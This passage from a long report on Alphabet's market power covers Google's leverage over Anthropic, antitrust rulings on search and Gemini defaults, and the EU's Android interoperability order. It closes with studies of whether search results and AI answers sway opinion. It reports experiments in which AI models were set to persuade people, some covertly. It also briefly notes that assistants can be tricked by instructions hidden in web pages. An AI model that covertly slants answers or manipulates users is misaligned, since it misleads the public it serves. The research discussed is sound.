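This dependence makes Google unlikely to cut Anthropic off, because it would lose a great deal of money. It protects Anthropic less well against small disadvantages, since Google would lose hardly anything by delivering a few of Anthropic's chips a month late.

A company that owned Google's chips and cloud but had no AI model could still raise prices, deliver late or refuse to renew. It would have less reason to do any of this to Anthropic, and no model team that could benefit from knowing Anthropic's plans. Owning Gemini as well therefore seems to give Google a motive to act against Anthropic and a use for inside information, more than it adds bargaining power. So far, Google has sold so much computing to Gemini's competitors that it seems to have put cloud revenue ahead of that motive.

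Amazon is in much the same position as Alphabet and probably has at least as much hold over Anthropic as Google does. Amazon values its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on its books. Alphabet's accounts refer only to "a private company", but Cape Fear Advisors calculates that all of Alphabet's stakes in private companies together equal about 31 percent of its revenue, or around $125 billion.

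A developer that relies on Google might also avoid supporting laws that Google dislikes, even if Google never threatens it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety law, in September 2025, even though the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps to fund, lobbied against it. But Anthropic bought far less from Google then than it does now.

### What the competition authorities found

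In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The commission had used its legal powers to obtain information from all five companies. The cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to limit what the developer did with others. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their partner's cloud.

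The staff was concerned that the partnerships could reduce other developers' access to computing and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for the partners to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of the report.

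In November 2024 the US Department of Justice asked the court in the search case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would help its larger rivals, and in March 2025 the department dropped the request and asked only for advance notice of future investments. Anthropic evidently thought at the time that it was better off with Google as an investor.

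Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether Google's partnership with Anthropic amounted to a merger. That depended largely on whether Google had gained "material influence" over Anthropic's commercial policy, a lower standard than control. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google had not and closed the case. A separate CMA inquiry into cloud services, which ended in July 2025, recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules. It did not recommend the same for Google, whose share of the British market was much smaller.

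The CMA closed the Anthropic case before Anthropic had signed any of the contracts in its 2026 prospectus. About a year later, Anthropic announced an order for up to a million TPUs, which it said was worth tens of billions of dollars. Google's shares in Anthropic still carry almost no votes, but under British merger rules a company can also gain material influence over another that becomes heavily dependent on it for supplies or finance. Anthropic's purchases from Google have grown enormously since the CMA's review.

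## Do defaults decide which search engine and AI assistant people use?

AI companies need to reach people as well as secure computing power. Alphabet has a big advantage in reaching them because Google Search comes preset in most browsers and on most phones, and Gemini now comes preset on many of the same devices. Defaults clearly affect which search engine people use, though not mainly because they are hard to change. When researchers made Google users choose a search engine, hardly any switched to Bing. But when researchers paid people to make Bing their default for two days, about two fifths of the group's searches were still on Bing two months later. The evidence on AI assistants is weaker and more mixed, since ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot even though OpenAI had no phone operating system or established browser of its own.

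### Why people keep a default

Suppose a man buys a laptop with Google preset as the search engine and never changes it. He may know the alternatives and think Google is the best, in which case the default makes no difference. But he may find it too much trouble to look for the setting, or never think about it. Or he may underestimate the alternatives because he has never used them.

These explanations predict different results if somebody intervenes:

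| Why people keep Google | They must choose, with help changing the setting | Bing becomes their default | They try Bing for two weeks, then must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know it is better | They stay with Google | They go back to Google | They go back to Google |
| Changing takes effort | Those who prefer Bing leave | Many stay, because going back takes effort too | Those who already preferred Bing stay |
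| They never think about it | Those who prefer Bing leave | Many stay without thinking about it | Those who already preferred Bing stay |
| They underrate Bing | They stay with Google | Some find that they like Bing | Some find that they like Bing |

Effort and inattention look similar in the table, but they stop different people from switching search engines. Changing a setting takes so little effort that it deters only people who hardly care which search engine they use, while inattention may keep people on one they would gladly pay to avoid.

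Regulators can require a screen that makes people choose a search engine. This should help Google's rivals if effort or inattention keeps people on Google against their wishes, but people who wrongly believe that the rivals are bad will just choose Google again.

### What the court found

In his August 2024 ruling, Judge Mehta found that about half of U.S. search queries came through browsers, search boxes and other access points covered by Google's exclusive contracts. Another 20 percent came through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, where Google is also the default. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google paid $26.3 billion for defaults in 2021, almost four times as much as it spent on everything else in search. Google paid Apple alone $20 billion in 2022.

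Apple asked Google in 2009 and 2012 to be allowed to preset other search engines while keeping its share of Google's advertising revenue. Google refused both times. Google used a different kind of contract with Android phone makers, which gave them the Play app store for free but required them to put Google's search box on the home screen and install Chrome. They could add a second browser, but only Samsung did, because the others thought duplicate apps made a phone worse. Mehta also found that many people don't know they have a default search engine or that they can change it.

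The large sums Google paid for defaults suggest that they make a difference. Google acknowledged that losing its place in Apple's Safari browser would cost it billions of dollars in revenue, PYMNTS reports. Half of all queries pass through a paid default, but many of those people would have picked Google anyway, so the default's effect is smaller than that share suggests. Some of the 20 percent who use downloaded Chrome, for example, are on Windows computers, where they had to pass over Microsoft's Edge browser, which comes with Bing, before accepting Chrome's default.

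A simple comparison of browsers has the same problem. On American desktop computers, Google has about 99 percent of searches in Chrome, where it is the default, and only 22 percent in Edge, where Bing is. The gap partly reflects who uses each browser, because people who care about using Google tend to leave Edge, and those who stay are more likely to be happy with Bing. Only an experiment can separate the effect of the default from the effect of users' existing preferences.

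### An experiment with search defaults

The best evidence comes from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited Americans from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. 1,461 people kept it for the full two months, and 96 percent of them used Google at the start. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth had consulted for Google in lawsuits, and Bing gave them data. They registered their analysis plan before the experiment began, which limits how far these ties could influence the results.

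The experiment randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. People in the control group only learned how to change their browser's bookmarks, and they made about 1 percent of their later searches on Bing.

People in the forced-choice group had to choose a default search engine and then got step-by-step help setting it. This removed almost all the effort of switching and made everyone briefly pay attention to the choice. Bing's share of their searches rose from 0.7 to 1.9 percent. Most of these people had Google as their default because they believed they preferred it.

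The researchers offered the switched-default group $10 to make Bing their default and use it for nearly all their searches for two days. Four in five accepted. After the two days, the researchers did not remind them that they could switch back. Bing had 73 percent of the group's searches during the two days, 50 percent a week after the start and 44 percent after two weeks. Its share levelled off at about 40 percent after four weeks. At the end, the researchers asked some of those still using Bing why they had stayed. Forty-two percent said they had forgotten to change back or didn't want to bother, and 38 percent said they wanted to keep using it.

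The last and largest group was offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. Even $1 brought Bing's share to 31 percent, so many people hardly minded which search engine they used. The share was 64 percent with $10 and 74 percent with $25, so some people would not give up Google for two weeks even for $25. When the two weeks ended, everyone in this group had to choose a default, with the same help as the forced-choice group. Bing still had 22 percent of their searches in the last week of the experiment.

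By then nobody was paying them to use Bing, and they had all just made a choice, so the effort of switching and inattention can't explain why so many stayed. The only difference between them and the forced-choice group was that they had used Bing. Two thirds of those who stayed and answered a later survey said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it (they could give more than one reason). People can get used to a product without learning that it is better, so some of Google's own users may prefer it only out of habit.

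The experiment also included 65 people who started with Bing. A forced choice had a larger effect on them, raising Google's share of their searches from about 4 to 18 percent. A paid trial of Google did no better, with a share of 16 percent, apparently because Bing users already knew what Google was like. A rule that made everyone choose, including people whose computers came with Bing, might therefore slightly increase Google's overall share.

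For some people on the paid trial, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. They noticed the worse results and rated Bing lower, but Bing's share after the trial fell by only about 3 percentage points. That drop could be chance, though the true effect could also be as large as 9 points. If the effect is small, a search company could let its results get somewhat worse without losing many users.

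Allcott and colleagues could not test phones, where Google's position is stronger and changing a default may be harder. Their participants were also younger and better educated than the average American, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10.

### What happens to 100 Google users

The table shows the experiment's final shares as numbers of people, out of 100 hypothetical Google users in each situation. The figures are shares of searches, so "22 people" means as much searching as 22 people would do.

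| What the researchers do | People on Bing at the end |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Make them choose | 2 or 3 |
| Pay them to try Bing for two weeks, then make them choose | 22 |
| Pay them to make Bing the default for two days, then leave them alone | 40 |

About 20 people therefore stay with Bing because they tried it, and would not have moved if simply given a choice. Switching the default adds another 18, most of whom seem never to have got round to going back. The exit survey gives a similar number, about 17 (42 percent of the 40 people still on Bing). The two numbers are close partly by luck, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one.

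A phone maker can change a default without asking or paying anyone. To estimate the effect of such a change, Allcott and colleagues built a mathematical model from their results. In it, 34 of every 100 people never reconsider their default, and about 18 percent of Chrome users prefer Bing once they know it. If Chrome came with Bing, those 34 would keep it, and so would about 12 of the other 66, for a total of about 46. The effort of changing the setting is worth less than a cent in the model, so it hardly affects the result.

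Many of those 46 would rather have Google. In the model, making Bing the default everywhere leads to an average loss of $73 per user per year. Starting people on Bing and making them choose after two weeks would be better. That would cut Google's share of desktop searches by about 15 points with almost no loss to users, although it would be hard to carry out.

If people paid attention to their choice of search engine, could switch without effort and had no mistaken beliefs about the alternatives, Google's share of searches on American desktops would fall from 89 to 76 percent. Defaults therefore explain some of Google's dominance, partly because they keep people from learning about other search engines, but most people would still choose Google.

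### Choice screens in Europe

After the European Commission's 2018 decision on Android, Google began asking people in Europe to choose from a list of search engines when they set up new phones. It auctioned places on the list to rivals from 2020, then made them free and lengthened the list in 2021. Allcott and colleagues report that the economists Decarolis, Li and Paternollo compared remedies in Europe and Russia and found that the European list had a small effect. Allcott and colleagues' own model predicts that showing a similar list in Chrome would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points.

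In Russia, where the competition authority forced a similar change in 2017, the domestic search engine Yandex gained more than ten percentage points of search share on Android phones over about two years. Russians already knew Yandex well, whereas most Europeans had never used the smaller search engines on their list and could only guess at their quality. This is consistent with the experiment, though Russia differs from the European Union in many ways.

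*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that should show whether people behave the same way on iPhones. It has fifteen conditions, nine of them on phones. Some participants choose from a list that includes Google, others from a list where Google is last or missing, and in one condition a small program makes DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, the default. The researchers will observe participants again later to see whether any change lasts. In January 2026 they were still collecting data.

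### Where Gemini comes preset

On Android phones, Google has been replacing its older voice assistant with Gemini, which people can start by saying "Hey Google" or holding down a button. In September 2025, Google began adding a Gemini button to Chrome on desktop computers in the United States that lets people ask about their open pages. A rival's browser extension can do something similar, but people have to find and install it first.

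Employers decide which AI assistant people use with Workspace. In January 2025, Google added Gemini, which used to cost extra, to business subscriptions and raised their price. A company that prefers ChatGPT or Claude can still buy one of them, but it then pays for two assistants.

Even on Android, Google does not fully control the default, because phone makers can customise the system. Google has been paying Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on its Galaxy phones, according to the American Economic Liberties Project. A company that owned only an AI model could try to make the same deal, if it had the money, so Google's combined ownership may have only a modest effect on which assistant is the default. It has a larger effect on what the assistant can do once it is on the phone, because Google decides which parts of Android each assistant can use.

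### Apple's Siri and the growth of ChatGPT

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would power Siri, the iPhone's assistant. The American Economic Liberties Project says the deal costs Apple $1 billion, compared with the estimated $20 billion a year that Google pays Apple for search. It concludes that Google is in effect subsidising Apple's use of Gemini. The group gives no evidence that one payment depends on the other, and Apple had good reason to want a better Siri.

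The Siri deal also gives Google less control than a search default. In Safari, people see Google's results and advertisements. With Siri, Apple keeps its own name on the product and has said it would run the models on its own devices and servers. Apple could later replace Gemini with another company's model without its customers having to change anything. Google's decisions in training Gemini may still influence the answers that iPhone users get, but Apple can adjust those answers.

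A chatbot can evidently become popular without being preset on devices, as ChatGPT did in its first two years. It already had about 300 million weekly users in December 2024, when Apple added it to Siri as an option. Presetting a chatbot also isn't enough to make it popular. Microsoft's Copilot comes preset in Windows and has used OpenAI's models from the start, yet it has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

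One reason may be that no chatbot was the default in 2022. People who wanted one had to find it themselves, and most found ChatGPT. Many of them had never tried Gemini. If assistants work like search engines, putting Gemini on their phones gives them an easy way to try it, and some will like it.

Defaults may partly explain why Gemini kept gaining users while its models fell behind. By August the Gemini app had nearly as many monthly users as ChatGPT, which had 1 billion, according to the American Economic Liberties Project. Monthly figures overstate the use of an assistant that people can open by pressing a button, because somebody who uses it once counts as much as somebody who uses it all day. Google also gives away a lot of AI, which may have attracted users too. Separating the effect of defaults from that of free access would take an experiment like the one on search.

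### Europe's order to open Android

A person can install ChatGPT on an Android phone in a minute, but the app cannot do everything Gemini can. For example, when someone's partner messages to ask for a flight number, Google's software can find it in an email and offer it unprompted. The European Commission announced a decision of 16 July under the Digital Markets Act that is meant to give other assistants equal access (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). About 60 percent of mobile users in the European Union have Android phones.

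The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* groups by what an assistant needs to do:

| Purpose | Features that Google must open |
|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | 1. Holding down the home button or navigation bar. 2. A spoken "hotword", even with the screen off. |
| Understanding the situation | 3. Data that apps store on the phone, in one place. 4. Unprompted suggestions based on the screen, location and other context. 5. Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. |
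| Taking action | 6. Tasks that other apps make available, such as sending a message. 7. Operating an app in the background as a person would. 8. Changing phone settings. |
| Running on the phone | 9. AI models already on the phone. 10. The rival's own AI models. 11. Working in the background. |

Google must open these features free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It cannot reserve them for the default assistant, and when it adds to a feature for Gemini, it must give rivals the addition at the same time. Users still have to agree before any assistant can read their data or act for them.

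Google must include most of this in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own hotwords at once, so that a person could ask one to play music and another to write an email. Many phones get new versions of Android late or not at all, so some people will wait longer. Until these changes reach people's phones, Gemini keeps most of its advantage in a market that is changing quickly.

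The decision still allows phone makers to choose which assistant comes preset and to take money for the position. If people are as inattentive to assistants as they are to search engines, many will never discover that the alternatives have improved. On the same day, the Commission told Google how to share search data with competitors.

### Security, and who checks the rivals

Google argues that the decision is dangerous because apps with such deep access would bypass protections that phone makers normally check (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google also says that it repeatedly offered other solutions and that the Commission discounted evidence of harm to users.

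An assistant that can read messages and operate a banking app could do a lot of damage if its developer is careless or if a criminal tricks it with instructions hidden in a web page. Gemini has the same kind of access and faces the same kind of attack, so the risk is a reason to test every assistant thoroughly rather than to allow only Google's.

The Commission partly accepted the objection. Google may set security and privacy conditions for five of the features: app data stored on the phone, suggestions based on context, and all three kinds of action. It must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when developers can start to apply. Each application should take no more than four weeks. Independent bodies, alongside Google, will certify assistants, and Google cannot add commercial conditions.

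Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the five features are almost exactly the ones that matter most to a competing assistant. Google would approve the independent certifiers and appoint the body that hears appeals. It could also withdraw a certificate, or temporarily suspend an assistant on evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. Some conditions are vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" (dangers that arise when an AI system acts by itself), which makes it hard for the Commission to tell whether Google has applied them fairly.

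The Commission was stricter with Apple. In an earlier decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, it said that Apple could not decide which companies would benefit. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation for the difference is that the Commission considers AI assistants riskier than devices such as headphones. The final decision also requires Google to publish fewer progress reports than the April draft, so competitors will find it harder to spot problems early.

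Somebody has to check these assistants, and Google knows Android best. But because it also owns Gemini, it has a strong commercial interest in the result. A small developer that waits several months for an appeal could lose its chance even if the appeal succeeds. The draft conditions in February should give a first indication of how strict Google intends to be.

### What Google may still pay for in the United States

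The American judgment regulates contracts more than technology. Judge Mehta entered it on 5 December 2025, and MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that the remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. Google may still pay Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year and to set a different one for uses such as private browsing.

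Similar rules apply to Gemini. Google cannot make a phone maker distribute its AI products in return for the Play app store (Mealey's, *Judge Issues Judgment Outlining Injunctions In Antitrust Suits Against Google*, 2025). Mehta's September opinion, parts of which Picker (2025) reproduces in *Antitrust*, also bars Google from making its payments for one app depend on the placement of another, requiring partners to keep Gemini for more than a year to get their share of revenue, or stopping partners from offering a rival's AI product at the same time. The ban on exclusive contracts lasts six years (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*).

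Google can pay Samsung to preset Gemini for a year, but it cannot threaten to withhold search payments if Samsung prefers ChatGPT. Samsung can also install both. These rules make it easier for a rival to bid, but the rival still needs the money. Judge Mehta wrote in 2024 that a new search company would have to pay partners billions of dollars and cover any revenue they lost by leaving Google (PYMNTS).

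He nevertheless refused to ban the payments. He thought a ban might hurt phone makers and browser companies, and eventually their customers, though he could not be sure. He also thought AI companies had more money to compete for defaults than older search rivals did, and said he would reconsider if competition did not recover. Built In's *AI Saved Google From an Antitrust Breakup. But at What Cost?* notes that he did not order choice screens either. They probably would not have changed much, given the European results.

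Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, and says Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, chose a single default because it was better for their users. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that Mehta had to decide whether a payment ban was necessary to restore competition before he considered the harm to Google's partners. A group of states warns that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

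A ban on Google paying to be the default search engine would have the most effect on devices whose software it does not own, above all the iPhone. Apple might then preset another search engine, or keep Google without being paid. The ban would not affect the fifth of American queries that come through downloaded copies of Chrome, because Google doesn't have to pay anyone to be the default in its own browser.

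## Can Alphabet's control over search results and AI answers move public opinion?

Many voters use Google to look up candidates and laws, partly because it is the default search engine. Experiments show that slanted search results and AI answers can change people's views, usually by modest amounts, and that much of the change fades within a month. Nobody has shown that Google secretly skews its results to help a party or candidate. But the European Commission has found that Google skews them to favor its own businesses, and Google has a few times used its search page to campaign openly against laws it disliked.

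### From a list of links to a written answer

In an ordinary search, Google's software ranks pages by relevance and quality. Publishers write the pages, and the reader decides which to open. Someone searching for whether rent control works may see pages from a tenants' group and a landlords' association on the same screen, and can guess from the names that they disagree.

To produce the AI Overview above that list, a version of Gemini works with Google's ranking systems to find relevant pages, then writes an answer that links to them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches from the United States in March and April 2026. The average overview cited eight pages. Nearly 30 percent of the websites the overviews drew on did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so Google evidently chooses sources for overviews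 somewhat differently from how it ranks those results.

In AI Mode, Gemini breaks the question into several searches, runs them itself and writes a longer answer, with no ordinary results underneath.

| | Ranked links | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the sources | Google ranks them, the reader chooses | Google's ranking systems and Gemini | Gemini, from searches it runs itself |
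| Who writes the words | Publishers | Gemini | Gemini |
| What the reader can check | Competing pages side by side | The cited pages and the results below | The cited pages, or a separate search |

Google's AI overviews can take a position where a list of links would have shown disagreement. In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues put 1,000 debate questions to Google, such as whether a country should reform its immigration laws (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026). A third of the overviews began with some form of yes or no, even if they gave both sides further down, compared with 6 percent of answers from a Gemini model tested separately.

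Overviews also vary more than ordinary results. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same search twice, 66 percent of the sources in either overview appeared in both, compared with 78 percent for ordinary results. An outsider who suspects a slight bias has to distinguish it from this random variation.

Most of this control comes from owning the search engine, because a search company could license another firm's model. Owning Gemini also lets Google decide how to train the model, and no outside supplier has to agree to a change or is likely to notice one. Owning both therefore adds to Google's control, though probably only modestly.

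### Can the order of results change votes?

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on search and voting. Participants read short profiles of two candidates and said which they preferred. They then used a mock search engine that put pages favouring one candidate first, and gave their preference again. In four of the five experiments, Americans judged the two main candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010. Participants in the fifth were undecided voters during India's 2014 election.

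Biased search rankings shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20 percent or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it, for instance by placing one page that favoured the other candidate near the top. Epstein (2023) later presented the research to a US Senate subcommittee in *America's Digital Shield*.

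The 20 percent is the growth in a candidate's support, not the share of voters who change sides. If 50 out of 100 undecided people lean towards a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, support has grown by 20 percent, but only 10 of the 100 people have changed sides.

Amit Singhal, who then ran Google Search, dismissed the research in 2015 as a flawed conspiracy theory and wrote that Google had never re-ranked results to manipulate opinion. Another objection is that the Americans in the experiments knew very little about the Australian candidates and got nearly all their information from the mock search engine, whereas voters in a real campaign have months of news, advertising and conversation. Among the Indian voters, who did know their candidates, the overall effect was only about half the headline figure.

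In 2021 the computer scientist Tim Draws and colleagues tested whether the order of search results alone changes people's attitudes. They showed people an evenly balanced set of results on a debated topic and varied only which side came first. The order made no difference to how far attitudes moved. People seemed instead to adopt whichever view was more common among the pages they read. If this is right, leaving pages out would influence readers more than reordering a balanced list. AI answers could then have more influence than rankings, because the material Gemini includes determines which views many readers see at all.

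Epstein has since made a much stronger claim in ProMarket, writing that Google has "likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. A researcher can use the number of undecided voters online and the size of the experimental effect to calculate how close an election must be for biased rankings to decide it, and therefore how many elections a search company might be able to swing if nothing counteracted the bias. This calculation does not show that Google's results were biased in any of those elections. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM reported that such manipulation would be extremely difficult to detect. That is a good reason to look for it, but it is not evidence that manipulation happened.

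### What AI answers add

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of an AI Overview in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms. The summaries shifted attitudes in the direction they emphasised by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Summaries that emphasised harms also changed policy support, but those that emphasised benefits had no clear effect on it.

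Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle changed attitudes slightly more but made no further difference to policy support. The benefit-framed summaries worked best on people who knew little about the issue and people who trusted AI. Xu, Dash and colleagues measured views straight after people had read the page, so they could not tell how long the change lasted.

A conversation is more persuasive than a fixed text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and instructed 19 AI models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Conversations with the leading models shifted their ratings about 9 to 12 points more than those of a control group. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted ratings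 by roughly 7 points, about 3 points less than a conversation with it. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

An AI Overview is like the written message and AI Mode is like the conversation, so Google may become more persuasive as it moves searchers from Overviews to AI Mode. But these models had instructions to persuade, which Google's models presumably don't have.

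Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the small model's replies. Many organisations could do the same, but very few have an audience like Google's. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a company that tuned its answers to persuade would probably make more factual errors that others could find.

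Experiments during real elections found smaller effects in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, paired 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the chatbot moved people by "a couple of percentage points", which is more than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. All the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

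AI can influence what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to get people to take actions such as signing a real petition with their name and email address.

The strongest evidence for doubt comes from a field experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that two months of covert persuasion hardly changed people's politics. The experiment is closer to how a secretly biased search engine would work than a single conversation that people know is part of a study. Openly biased answers may also persuade less. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they thought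 it was politically biased.

### How many votes could this move?

A rough calculation shows how much these effects might change the margin in an election. Suppose 100 million people vote and 10 percent are undecided. If 60 percent of the undecided see slanted results or answers, and 5 percent of those switch sides because of them, the slant moves 300,000 votes (100 million × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.05). Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 600,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points.

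The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Undecided | Exposed | Switch | Votes moved | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 60% | 5% | 300,000 | 0.6 points |
| Three fifths of the effect fades before the vote | 10% | 60% | 2% | 120,000 | 0.24 points |
| Few undecided voters, weak influence | 5% | 30% | 1% | 15,000 | 0.03 points |
| Effect as large as in the ranking experiments | 10% | 60% | 10% | 600,000 | 1.2 points |
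| Many undecided voters, strong influence | 15% | 80% | 10% | 1,200,000 | 2.4 points |

In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and Hillary Clinton needed all three to become president. A shift of 0.6 points toward her in each state would have won her only Michigan, while a shift of 1.2 points would have won her all three.

The weakest assumption is the share of people who switch their vote. The persuasion experiments mostly measure how far people move on a scale of agreement, and a person can move several points without changing their vote. The calculation also assumes that every answer is slanted the same way and that nobody notices and responds. Given the eight-week field experiment, the lower figures look more realistic for a slight, hidden slant. A slant strong enough to produce the higher figures would probably be noticed.

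### Do people stop at the answer?

Readers could limit the influence of an AI answer by checking its sources, but very few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 15 percent of visits to pages without an AI Overview and in 8 percent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1 percent of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 percent without.

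Google tends to show overviews for longer searches and for questions, and these searches might lead to fewer clicks anyway. The difference remained when Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but their observational study could not establish the cause. They also collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people had seen.

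A later experiment makes it fairly clear that overviews reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen randomly varied whether about 1,000 users saw overviews over two weeks. According to Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and increased the number of searches without any click by 33 percent, and users were no more satisfied. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates from changes in traffic that overviews reduced visits to English-language Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent.

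Overviews appeared on 18 percent of searches in the Pew study and have become much more common since. If they now appear on 43 percent of searches and reduce clicks on those searches by 38 percent, they reduce total clicks by about 16 percent, assuming that the affected searches used to produce as many clicks as the others.

People often stopped at the results page even before AI overviews existed, but now they read a finished answer there instead of a few headlines. The links in these answers may also reassure people who never open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which adding citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the citations were wrong.

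### How accurate are the answers?

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used an AI model to divide 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. The pages supported 89 percent of the claims, did not mention 7 percent, contradicted 2.7 percent and gave conflicting information about 1.4 percent. The average overview contained about 13 claims, one or two of which lacked proper support. An unsupported claim may still be true, but readers can't confirm it by following the links.

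Some mistakes come from poor sources. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won. The overview named Paul. One of its sources was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, and the claim appeared in none of the others. A similar mistake about an election result on polling day could discourage people from voting.

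Researchers disagree about whether AI overviews cite more credible sources than ordinary search results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery gave the websites in overviews an average of 0.73 and those on the first page of ordinary results 0.61. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress and each losing candidate was known for. Using another rating system, they found that 11.4 percent of the rated sources in overviews were of questionable credibility, compared with 10.6 percent in ordinary results and 15.0 percent in Gemini's answers. Their difference between overviews and ordinary results is small, and the two teams used different questions and ratings.

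Health answers have raised more serious concerns. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit in which the vast majority of AI overviews about pregnancy and baby care left out basic medical safeguards.

### Do the results favour one side?

Google handles political searches more cautiously than others, at least while events are still developing. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery got an AI overview for 7.5 percent of trending searches about politics, compared with 13.7 percent of all trending searches. Google says it limits overviews on sensitive and fast-changing subjects. But when Grossman and colleagues asked their question about American politicians, an overview appeared 94 percent of the time. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because questions are far more likely than keywords to produce an overview. In 2024 Google also stopped the Gemini chatbot from answering many questions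 about elections and referred people to Search instead.

The most detailed recent audit of political balance found a tilt to the right, whereas American conservatives usually complain of a tilt to the left. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used automated browsers to enter neutral searches such as "who should I vote for" on four search engines before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They counted how often parties, politicians and issues appeared in the headlines and web addresses of the results.

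In the five European countries studied, the radical right's share of Google's political mentions was 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo also favoured the radical right, which suggests a cause common to search engines. In the United States, Google mentioned the two parties about equally often, but 83 percent of the issues it mentioned mattered more to Republicans, or 62 percent excluding the economy. The other three search engines were more balanced.

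Damião and colleagues counted mentions without considering tone, so an article attacking a radical-right party counted the same as one praising it. They also could not determine the cause. Radical-right pages may attract more clicks or be better optimised for search, and the researchers mention deliberate changes by the search companies only as one possibility.

Audits using other methods have reached different conclusions. In 2019 The Economist compared how often news sites appeared in Google's results with their audience and accuracy, and found no evidence of ideological bias. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries from three AI browsers were less politically biased than the original articles, although about one in six summary sentences contained something the article did not fully support.

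### Has Google tilted its results on purpose?

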